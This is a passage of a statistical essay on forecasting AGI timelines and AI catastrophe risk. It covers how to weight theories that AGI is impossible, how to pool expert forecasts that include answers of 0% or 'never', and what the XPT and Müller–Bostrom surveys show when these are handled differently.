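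| Chance of AGI in the first year | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036, initial weight of 20% | Weight on impossibility after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

In the last row, the optimist about AI's early prospects ends up fairly sure (67%) that AGI is impossible, because so many years without it would otherwise be surprising. Davidson finds this conclusion implausible and treats it as a reason to reject starting figures as high as 1/10. That is reasonable, but it means his opinion about impossibility influenced the rest of the model. A reader who found 67% believable would not have this reason to reject high starting figures.

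His final forecasts also include models that count researchers or computing power instead of years. They give impossibility an initial weight of 10% in the central and high cases and 20% in the low case:

| Case | Initial weight on impossibility | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 18% | 35% |

Davidson says he set these weights by intuition, so they illustrate the method and aren't evidence that 10% is correct. They also explain little of the gap between the forecasts. Before any updating, raising the weight from 10% to 20% cuts the probability of AGI by only about a ninth, while the low forecast for 2036 is an eighteenth of the high one.

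The dates are now of historical interest. They leave out everything known about how AI systems work, by design, and everything after 2020. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power were in the 2030s. Davidson's 8% is an estimate that an outsider with very little information might reasonably have made in 2021.

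### Updating the weight after a milestone

When Davidson put the first-year chance of AGI at 1/300, 64 years without AGI raised the weight on impossibility, *w*, only from 20% to 23%, because a long wait was also likely under the rival model. An analyst can learn more from a milestone that is much more likely under one theory than the other. Suppose *w* starts at 20%, and AI has a 5% chance of reaching the milestone by a certain date if the impossibility theory is true and a 60% chance if its rival is true.

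| Outcome | Theory true | Rival true | New *w* | Risk estimate if *r* stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached | 0.2 × 5% = 1% | 0.8 × 60% = 48% | 1/49 = 2% | 9.8% |
| Milestone missed | 0.2 × 95% = 19% | 0.8 × 40% = 32% | 19/51 = 37% | 6.3% |

Before the date, the analyst gives the milestone a 49% probability of being reached. The average of the two possible values of *w*, weighted by their probabilities, is again 20%. It must be, because an analyst who already expected *w* to fall should have lowered it at the start.

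If the impossibility theory has no bearing on the milestone, the milestone has a 60% chance whether or not the theory is true. Reaching it then leaves the theory's weight *w* at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48), or 20%, however impressive the achievement.

The last column of the table keeps *r* fixed, which may be wrong. An early milestone could show that AI is advancing faster than the rival theory implies, and the analyst might then revise *r* as well as *w*.

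### The mathematical results of 2026

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year.

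AI reached the milestone in less than three years. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal AI system's proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

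These results are weaker evidence against the theory that AGI is impossible than they may appear, because *w* depends on how much better the rival theory predicted them, and that theory also predicted them poorly. OpenAI had set its system to work on all six of the problems then unsolved, but its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

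The ESPAI median doesn't determine what researchers would have said about the first three years. For a rough figure, assume that the chance of success is the same every year. A 50% chance within 27 years then implies 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or 7.4%, within three. If the rival theory gave the milestone a 7.4% chance and *w* was 20% beforehand, the new *w* depends on what the impossibility theory implied:

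| Chance of the milestone by late 2026 if the impossibility theory is true | New *w* |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.3% |
| 3.7% | 11% |
| 7.4% | 20% |

The theory that machines could never do original mathematics belongs in the top row, and anyone who held it should now have almost abandoned it. Most published theories belong much lower down. Lucas accepted that machines could outdo people in nearly everything except recognising their own Gödel formulas. He never denied that machines could produce derivations from fixed rules, and a proof in Lean is such a derivation. Van Rooij and colleagues argue about learning from examples of human behaviour, so their theorem wouldn't cover a system that also learned by trying out proofs and checking them. Theories about consciousness or divine protection don't rule out any mathematical result.

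Landgrebe and Smith are harder to assign to a row. They say that no machine can cope with new kinds of situations, and a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for over 160 years might seem to be one. They could answer that mathematics, like Go, has fixed rules, so even a very hard problem isn't a new kind of situation. That answer would be more persuasive if they had said beforehand which mathematical achievements their theory allowed. Something like the third row seems fair, though another reader could defend the second or the fourth.

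It is also debatable how much the AI systems did alone. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. According to The Pioneer, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes, partly using OpenAI's tools, and OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from this use had helped improve its models. This slightly weakens the proofs as evidence against the theory that machines can succeed only with human guidance, though it casts no doubt on the proofs themselves.

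The two proofs shouldn't count as two independent tests either. Once AI had solved one Millennium Prize problem, both theories should have assigned a higher probability to its solving another. Suppose an analyst with *w* at 20% applied the 5% and 60% from the earlier example to each proof. The weight would fall to 2% and then to 0.2%, but the second drop would mostly count the same evidence again.

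The best protection against adjusting these numbers afterwards is to ask for them in advance. A survey could ask people who believe that AGI is impossible how likely several milestones are by a stated year. The list should include milestones that AI may well miss. The same ESPAI survey, for example, gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years. An analyst who lowers *w* whenever AI succeeds has to be willing to raise it when AI fails.

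A believer can always defend the theory by saying that it never excluded the latest achievement. This keeps *w* from falling, but it makes the theory less relevant to the forecast. Suppose Ben accepts that machines may do all scientific research and run companies, and denies only that they will truly be intelligent. His theory no longer implies zero risk. If the risk is 5% when his revised theory is true and 10% when it is false, a weight of 20% gives a total risk of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%, compared with 8% for the original theory.

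### The cost of including a false theory

Under the logarithmic score, giving weight *w* to an impossibility theory that is probably false can increase a mixture's total penalty by only a limited amount. Let *P* be the rival theory's probability for everything that actually happened, over any number of forecasts. The mixture's probability for the same outcomes is at least (1 − *w*)*P*, because the impossibility theory can't reduce this amount. The mixture's total penalty is therefore at most −ln(*P*) − ln(1 − *w*). The first term is the rival's own penalty, so including the impossibility theory adds at most −ln(1 − *w*).

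| Initial weight on the false theory | Greatest possible extra penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 4.61 |
| 100% | No limit |

The rival theory gave the earlier milestone a 60% chance and the mixture gave it 49%, so when AI reaches it, the mixture's extra penalty is ln(0.60/0.49), or about 0.20. The false theory's weight is then 2%, which can add at most another 0.02. The total therefore cannot exceed the 0.22 in the table, even if the analyst makes a thousand more forecasts.

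The limit holds only if the analyst keeps updating *w*. Suppose the impossibility theory gave zero probability to each of ten achievements, and all ten happen. An analyst who updates loses 0.22 on the first and nothing afterwards, because *w* then drops to zero. An analyst who keeps *w* at 20% out of respect for the theory's supporters loses 0.22 each time, or 2.2 in total.

The mixture is also compared only with the rival theory, so a mixture that does nearly as well as a poor rival is still a poor forecaster. The logarithmic score measures the accuracy of probabilities, not the harm that follows from acting on them. Giving a false theory a weight of 50% worsens the score by at most 0.69 points, but it can halve the estimated risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe can happen only once, the analyst may get no chance to correct the error.

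## Combining probabilities when some forecasters answer zero

An analyst who knows why Ben answers 0% can give his theory a weight and build a mixture. But many data sets contain only numbers, so the analyst has to use a formula to combine the zeros with the other answers. Suppose ten forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The combined forecast can range from 0% to 12.9%, depending on the formula and on how the analyst treats the two zeros.

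### Three formulas

Call the forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and let *o*₁ to *o*ₙ be the corresponding odds.

| Formula | Calculation | Result for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 10.3% |
| Median | The middle forecast in order of size, or halfway between the middle two | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *O*/(1 + *O*), where *O* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 0% |

The other eight forecasts don't affect the last result. As with Ana and Ben, a single zero makes the product of the odds 0, provided that nobody answers 100%, and the *n*th root of 0 is 0. Giving the sceptic less weight doesn't help, because the weighted formula raises each person's odds to the power of that person's weight, and 0 to any positive power is 0. Even a forecaster with a weight of one in a thousand can therefore force the result to 0%.

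*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and considers it a protection, because it lets every member of a group block outcomes they "absolutely detest". That makes sense if the numbers represent preferences, but Ben's zero is a forecast, which can be wrong.

If one forecaster answers 0% and another answers 100%, the formula gives no result, because the odds for 100% are 1/0, or infinite, and zero times infinity is undefined. Replacing the answers with nearby numbers gives a result, but whether the catastrophe comes out as likely or unlikely can depend on tiny margins that neither forecaster stated. If Ben's 0% stands for one in a million and Carla's 100% stands for 99.9%, their pooled forecast is 3.1%. If Ben meant 0.1% and Carla was within one in a million of certainty, it is 96.9%.

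### What each formula takes for granted

The arithmetic mean is the right formula if exactly one forecaster has the correct model and each is equally likely to be that person, because it gives every forecast a weight of 1/*n*. In the panel, the two zeros put a weight of 20% on there being no risk, and the other eight forecasts average 12.9%, so the result is 0.8 × 12.9%, or 10.3%. This is the same calculation as (1 − *w*)*r*, except that *w* depends on how many sceptics accepted the invitation instead of being chosen by anyone. If five more people who agree with Ben had joined, *w* would be 47% and the mean would fall to 6.9% without any new evidence about the risk.

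High forecasts strongly affect the arithmetic mean. The person who said 50% contributes 5 percentage points to the panel's mean of 10.3%, and the mean would still be 5% if the other nine all answered zero.

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked forecasts. Replacing both zeros with one in a million, or even with 4%, would leave the panel's median at 5%. This makes it hard for one eccentric answer to distort the result, but a forecaster with excellent reasons for a very low number has no more influence than one whose number is slightly below the median. If more than half of a panel answers zero, the median is 0% even if everybody else says 50%.

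Averaging log odds makes sense if each forecast reflects the strength of the forecaster's evidence. In Neyman's ideal case, forecasters start from the same prior and have separate pieces of evidence that are independent given the outcome. Adding up their shifts from the prior, measured in log odds, then gives exactly the right answer. Real forecasters have mostly read the same papers, so Neyman recommends much smaller weights to avoid counting much of the evidence several times. On this view, a forecast of zero would require infinitely strong evidence, which nobody has.

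Taking the geometric mean of odds also relies on confident forecasters having good reason for their confidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, consider one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, and the arithmetic mean gives about 25%. If the confident expert is calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 0.1% happen one time in a thousand, 3% is sensible, because the other expert has no evidence either way. But if a confident expert is badly wrong even once, the pooled forecast can incur a penalty so large that the analyst never recovers the loss. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts are calibrated, or at least that none of them understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. A mistaken zero violates even the looser assumption, because it understates the real risk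 by an infinite factor.

An earlier paper, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), links the choice of formula to the scoring rules used in tournaments. It looks for the pooled forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over copying a forecaster chosen at random, whatever the outcome. This forecast is the arithmetic mean under the quadratic score and the geometric mean of odds under the logarithmic score.

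Suppose Ana says 10% and Ben says 0.1%. An analyst who copies one of them at random has an expected logarithmic penalty of 4.605 if the catastrophe happens and 0.053 if it doesn't. Pooling the two forecasts with the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, with penalties of 4.562 and 0.010, so pooling lowers the penalty by 0.043 either way. If Ben says exactly 0%, the pooled forecast is also 0%. Pooling and random copying then both have an infinite expected penalty if the catastrophe happens, so the improvement from pooling can't be measured in that case.

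This result matches each formula to a score but doesn't show that either formula is closer to the truth. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgement. The logarithmic score suits people who consider 1% and 0.1% very different, and the quadratic score suits people who consider them similar. That difference should matter to anyone forecasting human extinction, which is a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds. However, the formula fails when a forecaster answers zero, at the end of the scale where it is most useful.

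### New evidence and separate causes

Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Suppose Ana says 10%, Ben says 0%, and evidence arrives that had a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Ana moves to 50% and Ben stays at 0%, so their mean is 25%. If the analyst had averaged their original forecasts to get 5% and then updated on the evidence, the result would have been 32.1%.

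The discrepancy disappears if the analyst also updates the weights. Ana's forecast implied an 18% chance of seeing the evidence, and Ben's implied 10%. Ana's weight therefore rises from 1/2 to 18/28, which gives a pooled probability of 18/28 × 50% = 32.1%. The arithmetic mean responds properly to evidence as long as the analyst keeps adjusting the weights, as in any mixture. The geometric mean of odds stays at 0% regardless of the evidence if Ben is in the group.

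*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a different objection, that pooling odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, exactly one of three outcomes must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

Zeros can greatly widen the gap between pooling a total directly and adding up its pooled parts. Suppose Ana puts a 10% chance on a catastrophe caused by AGI and 0% on one caused by weaker systems, while Ben does the reverse. Both put the total at 10%, so their pooled total is 10%. But if the analyst pools their odds for each cause separately, each cause gets 0%. Pooling the three outcomes (AGI catastrophe, weaker-system catastrophe and no catastrophe) in a single step makes the probabilities add up, but it gives a 0% chance of any catastrophe,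 which neither Ana nor Ben believes. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each cause and 10% in total. A group that has broken its question into causes or stages should therefore be especially wary of pooling odds when the answers include zeros.

### Clipping the zeros or dropping them

An analyst who wants to use the geometric mean of odds first has to handle any zeros, usually by dropping them or by clipping them, which means replacing each zero with a small positive number.

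| Treatment of the two zeros | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 0% | 10.3% | 5% | 0% |
| Clipped at one in a million | 10.3% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Clipped at 0.01% | 10.3% | 5% | 2.1% |
| Clipped at 0.1% | 10.3% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Clipped at 1% | 10.5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Dropped | 12.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Clipping hardly affects the mean or the median, but it changes the geometric mean of odds by a factor of six. If a share *z* of the panel answers zero, the pooled odds are proportional to the clipping limit raised to the power *z*, provided the limit is small. Here *z* is 0.2, so every tenfold cut in the limit multiplies the pooled odds by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The result keeps falling towards zero as the limit falls. A published estimate of "3.2%, with zeros clipped" therefore depends heavily on the analyst's guess about what two of the ten forecasters meant.

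The precision of the answer format sometimes suggests what to substitute for zero. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, analysed a tournament in which 2,365 people forecast 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013. Forecasters gave probabilities to two decimal places, so the smallest nonzero answer was 0.01, and a zero could stand for anything below half a percent. Satopää and colleagues replaced 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. They mention other researchers who used 0.02 and 0.98, and some who discarded forecasts below 0.001 or above 0.999. They found that the exact limit made little difference to their results, as long as it was reasonable.

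That reassurance doesn't apply to human extinction. The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance hardly matters when forecasting whether a bailout will be ratified, but it may be the whole disagreement between forecasters about extinction. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, so a limit of 1% would have replaced more than half of their answers.

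Some analysts instead set the limit at a percentile of the data, which looks more objective. For example, they might raise every forecast below the 5th percentile to that percentile. The method fails when zeros are common. With two zeros among ten forecasts, the 5th percentile is itself zero, so clipping changes nothing.

Dropping the zeros avoids having to choose a limit, but it also assigns the sceptics an opinion. Leaving the two of them out of a geometric mean of odds gives the same result as recording both at 7.4%, the pooled forecast of the other eight, which is a strange number to attribute to somebody who answered 0%. Dropping them would be reasonable if they had refused to answer for reasons unrelated to the risk, as is sometimes true of protest answers.

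### Evidence about accuracy

Most of the direct evidence comes from forecasts of political and economic events over weeks or months. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Their method takes the geometric mean of odds and then "extremizes" it, which means raising it to a power to push the result towards 0% or 100%. It beat several widely used alternatives. Neyman reports that a power of 2 did well on real data.

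The tournament with 166 questions allows a finer comparison using the Brier score, which is the average quadratic penalty, so lower is better. A weighted running average of probabilities scored 0.111. A version that averaged log odds scored 0.102, but it also made its forecasts more extreme, by an amount fitted to other questions in the tournament. A third method, which averaged the probabilities and then made the result more extreme in a similar way, scored 0.104. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from making the forecasts more extreme, and only a little from averaging log odds.

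If a group's average forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, almost any formula that gives more extreme results will do better. The geometric mean of odds is one such formula when all the forecasts are below 50%, because it is then lower than the arithmetic mean unless everyone agrees. Satopää and colleagues sorted their forecasters into five levels of self-rated expertise and found that all five groups were underconfident, the least expert most of all.

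The other evidence that Neyman and Roughgarden cite for pooling odds is a 2021 analysis by Sevilla, who recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default. A test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus supported him. It gave more weight to recent forecasts:

| Formula | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 |
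| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The advantage is consistent but small. Giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of formula, since without that weighting the geometric mean of odds had a worse Brier score of 0.130. Metaculus forecasters were also underconfident in the early years and became better calibrated later. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, the median and the geometric mean of odds performed almost identically.

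*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested Neyman's formula, which sets the amount of extremizing based on the number of forecasters. On Metaculus questions, the formula did better than all the simple methods when the starting point was even odds, and it slightly beat the platform's combined forecast on the logarithmic score.

More recent results come from the XPT, whose organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the current trend. These results support combining forecasts, but they don't compare the median with the other two formulas.

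### Why the results may not apply to extinction

None of these tests shows how to treat a literal zero. The Metaculus data ran from 1% to 99%, and Satopää and colleagues removed every 0 and 1 before pooling. The geometric mean of odds did well in these tests, but the data contained none of the zeros that cause its worst problem.

Forecasts of rare events are also very hard to test. If a group gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is only moderately strong evidence that 1% was too high, because there would be a 5% chance of that result if 1% were right. Testing whether 0.1% is too high takes about ten times as many events. Even with enough questions, the Brier score, which both large comparisons used, barely distinguishes such small probabilities.

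Extinction forecasts are also hard to calibrate. People can learn to forecast elections accurately because they soon find out when they were wrong, but nobody gets this feedback about extinction. Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose extinction forecasts to trust either. In the XPT, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the record doesn't favour either group's view of extinction.

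The low forecasts did badly on AI in particular. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did reach that level. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. Four related questions are a small sample, and underestimating progress isn't the same as underestimating danger. Still, pooling odds gives extra influence to low forecasts, which here came mostly from the superforecasters, the group that underestimated AI progress more.

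Extremizing is riskier still. Without the zeros, the panel's geometric mean of odds is 7.4%, and squaring the odds lowers this to 0.6%. But squaring is only correct if the forecasters started from even odds. In Neyman's more general formula, the analyst doubles the group's average shift from its starting point. If the forecasters started from 1%, doubling their shift up to 7.4% gives 39%. Nobody knows the right starting point for human extinction by machines, so although extremizing helps with election forecasts, it could move this estimate a long way in either direction.

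### The zeros in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, seven of the 163 forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those seven came from superforecasters. Among the nonzero forecasts, the lowest was about one in 100 billion, the 5th percentile was about one in a million, the median was about 1%, and the 95th percentile was about 37%.

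The organisers focused on medians, so they could leave the zeros in. Removing six zeros from the 88 superforecasters' answers would move the median up by only three places in the ranked list. An independent reanalysis left out all seven zeros as nonsensical and converted each remaining forecast to a constant yearly risk. The arithmetic mean of these yearly risks was 0.12%. The geometric mean of odds was 0.0055% a year, or roughly 0.4% by 2100.

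If the zeros are left in, the geometric mean of odds is 0%. Replacing them with one in a million gives about 0.3%, and replacing them with one in a billion gives about 0.2%. The replacement value matters fairly little because only 4% of the answers were zeros. The choice of formula matters far more, since the arithmetic mean of the yearly risks was 22 times the geometric mean of odds even with the zeros excluded.

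Answers to other questions suggest what the seven people who gave a zero to extinction from AI meant. Nine of 159 participants gave a zero to extinction from natural causes other than disease, which include asteroids and supervolcanoes. They probably rounded down, since it is hard to imagine a theory that rules out a large enough asteroid. Five of 157, all of them superforecasters, gave a zero to extinction from any cause, which implies a zero for AI. If those five were consistent and answered both questions, most of the seven AI zeros came from people who doubted that anything would wipe out humanity, and very few from people with a theory about AI in particular.

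The form didn't force anyone to round. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million, so many of them were willing to type very small numbers, and the people who answered 0% could have done the same. Perhaps they saw no point in counting decimal places, which is a reason to ask them rather than assume they were certain.

### Information, overconfidence or a missing answer

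Whether a zero should override other forecasts depends on what its author could have known. Imagine a ring hidden under one of three cups. Ana has looked under the first cup and Ben under the second, and an analyst asks each of them how likely it is that the ring is under the third. If Ben has found the ring, he says 0%. Ana saw nothing, so she says 50%. The right answer is 0%, which is also the geometric mean of odds, while the arithmetic mean is 25%. Ben's zero is excellent information, and the analyst should want it to win. (If neither of them found the ring, both say 50% and the right answer is 100%, which no kind of average would give.)

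People who forecast an AI catastrophe can't observe the outcome in advance. If Ben answers zero because of an argument, Ana can read the same argument and find it unconvincing. If he had private evidence strong enough to settle the question, he could show it to her. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that XPT participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much. It is unlikely that any of them withheld a decisive proof.

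One argument in defense of the zeros is that low forecasts contain information the arithmetic mean nearly ignores. If Ana says 10%, their arithmetic mean is about 5% whether Ben says 0.1% or 0.01%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. This is a good argument for taking small numbers seriously, but it supports a zero only if the zero also came from a careful estimate. In that case, Ben should be able to say how small the number was before he rounded it.

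Results from the geopolitical tournament support treating zeros as overconfidence. Each of the 166 questions received at least one forecast of 0 and at least one of 1. One of the two had to be wrong each time, so people were certain and mistaken at least 166 times. This doesn't give an error rate, because most of the zeros may have been right, but it shows that in a large group somebody will usually claim certainty about a question that remains open. Clipping a zero keeps it as a low forecast without treating it as infinite evidence, but the choice of limit is arbitrary.

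Excluding forecasts of exactly 0% can never lower the combined estimate, because it removes answers from only the bottom of the scale. Excluding answers of 100% as well would look fairer, but it would do little to offset this effect in a survey where hardly anyone is certain of extinction. Some people defend excluding zeros on the grounds that nobody who answers exactly 0% has taken the question seriously. That is sometimes true, but exclusion also discards the opinions of people who hold a considered theory, including some who have written books about it.

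The dispute is hard to settle because the right treatment depends on why a forecaster answered zero. Dropping the zero suits an answer given in protest, and clipping it suits a small number that was rounded down. Neither suits a zero that comes from a theory that the event is impossible. Such a theory should get a weight that doesn't depend on how many of its supporters joined the panel. Suppose both zeros in the panel come from such a theory and the analyst gives it a weight of 5%. The other eight forecasts pool to 7.4%, so the estimate is 0.95 × 7.4%, or about 7.1%. With a weight of 20%, it would be about 6%. Both estimates are too low if the other eight forecasters had already allowed for the theory in their answers.

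### What to publish together

If the analyst can't find out what the zeros meant, no single formula is safe to publish alone. A useful report would include:

- the number of answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% in each group, and the smallest number the form accepted;
- the median and the arithmetic mean with every answer left as given;
- the geometric mean of odds without the zeros, and with the zeros clipped at two limits a thousandfold apart, such as 0.1% and one in a million.

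The higher limit shouldn't exceed the low answers that several people gave. Otherwise, someone who answered 0% would be assigned a higher probability than someone who answered 0.01%.

The two clipped results also show whether the geometric mean of odds is stable enough to be the headline figure. Cutting the limit by a factor of a thousand divides the pooled odds by 1,000^*z*, where *z* is the share of zeros. This factor is about 2 when a tenth of the panel answers zero. With a smaller share of zeros, the choice of limit changes the result less than twofold, which is small compared with most disagreements about AI risk. With a larger share, the median is a better headline, unless about half the answers are zero, in which case the share of zeros is the main finding. The arithmetic mean belongs in the report in every case, partly because calculations of expected harm need it.

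The analyst should choose the headline formula and the limits before seeing the data, because the variants differ enough that almost anyone could choose one that gives the result they prefer. For the ten forecasters, the published result might read: "Two of ten answered exactly 0% and none answered 100%, on a form that accepted decimals. The median was 5% and the mean 10.3%. The geometric mean of odds was 7.4% without the zeros, 3.2% with them set to 0.1%, and 0.8% with them set to one in a million."

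## Combining forecast dates when some forecasters answer never

A date forecast is usually a curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. The standard curves in statistics all rise to 100%, because they describe events that are certain to happen eventually. If Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will never arrive, none of these curves fits her opinion, because hers should level off at 70%.

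### A curve that stops short of 100%

Medical statisticians have the same problem with relapses. Treatment cures some patients, who will never relapse however long their doctors follow them. The statisticians therefore use a mixture called a cure model:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − π)*F*₀(*t*).

Here π is the probability that the event never happens, *F*₀(*t*) is the probability that it happens by year *t* if it happens at all, and *F*(*t*) is the unconditional probability that it happens by year *t*.

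Suppose Ana gives AGI a 70% chance of ever arriving, with a median date of 2040 if it does. Her probability of AGI by 2040 is then 70% × 50%, or 35%. Her probability never exceeds 70% for any year, so she would have to answer "never" if a form asked for the year by which AGI is 90% likely.

Ana's year of even odds is later than 2040. Her overall probability reaches 50% when *F*₀ reaches 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. If *F*₀ closes half of its remaining distance to 100% every 14 years after 2026, that happens in 2051. Both 2040 and 2051 correctly describe her opinion, and a report that gives only one of them should say which it is. If π were above 50%, her overall probability would never reach 50%.

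Ana's π, her probability of "never", should also rise as years pass without AGI, just as a treatment is more likely to have worked the longer a patient goes without a relapse. If 2040 passes without AGI, her π should rise from 30% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50), or 46%. Years without AGI raised the weight on impossibility in Davidson's model for the same reason.

### Averaging curves or averaging years

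Two more people, Emil and Ben, also give forecasts. Emil gives "never" a 10% probability. If AGI does arrive, his median date is 2033, and *F*₀ closes half of its remaining distance to 1 every seven years. Ben is certain that AGI will never arrive. An analyst can't average their dates, because Ben has none, and any number substituted for his answer will dominate the average. But the analyst can average their probabilities for each year, since Ben's is always 0%.

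| Method | Chance by 2040 | Year of even odds | Highest probability ever reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ben out and average the other two curves | 51% | 2039 | 80% |
| Take the middle of the three probabilities each year | 35% | 2051 | 70% |
| Average all three curves | 34% | 2068 | 53% |

The year of even odds comes 29 years earlier if Ben is left out than if all three curves are averaged. The averaged curve levels off at 100% minus the average π, as a mixture of three equally weighted opinions should. But as with any arithmetic mean, the result depends on the number of sceptics on the panel. If one more person agreed with Ben, the curve would level off at 40% and never reach even odds. To avoid this dependence, an analyst can average only Ana's and Emil's curves and multiply the result by one minus a chosen weight on Ben's theory, unless Ana's and Emil's values of π already allow for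 that theory.

### Leaving the never answers out

Müller and Bostrom's form offered a menu of years from 2012 to 5000 and a "never" box. They excluded the "never" answers (2, 7 and 28 out of 170 for the three probabilities) from their averages. The published medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075, and the paper's abstract reports a nine in ten chance by 2075.

That last date describes only the people who thought the probability would ever reach 90%. Ranking the other 28 after everyone who gave a year includes them without inventing a date for them. If all 170 people answered, 142 of them gave a year, and the median of the whole group falls between the 85th and 86th answers. Since 85/142 is about 60%, the new median is at about the 60th percentile of the answers with a year.

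The paper doesn't give that percentile, but we can estimate it roughly from the summary figures by assuming that the waiting times, counted from 2013, follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve) with the published median and mean. For the 90% question, this assumption gives a standard deviation of 434 years, reasonably close to the actual 396.

| Probability of HLMI | Never answers | Published median | New median's rank among the dated answers | Estimated new median |
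|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2022 | 51st percentile | 2022 |
| 50% | 7 | 2040 | 52nd percentile | 2042 |
| 90% | 28 | 2075 | 60th percentile | about 2100 |

Leaving out the "never" answers hardly affects the widely quoted date of 2040, but it makes the 90% date about 25 years too early. Means would be useless here because they depend on the year substituted for "never". The published mean for the 90% date was 2183. Entering the 28 "never" answers as 5000, the latest year respondents could choose, would raise it to 2647, and a later limit would raise it further.

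The "never" answers also put bounds on π, the chance a forecaster gives to "never". Someone who answers "never" for 90% but gives a year for 50% must have a π between 10% and 50%. If everyone answered consistently, 2 people had a π of at least 90%, 5 were between 50% and 90%, 21 were between 10% and 50%, and 142 were at 10% or below. The group's average π was therefore between 4% and 18%. Most of that range comes from the 142 people whose π could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and one extra question would have removed that uncertainty.

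Another solution is to offer "never" as one of a few broad categories. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". The analyst doesn't have to convert any answers, and the median is "more than 25 years" with or without the sceptics. But the 25% is a share of respondents, not a probability, because choosing "never" doesn't show how certain a fellow was.

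### Coding never as 100 million years

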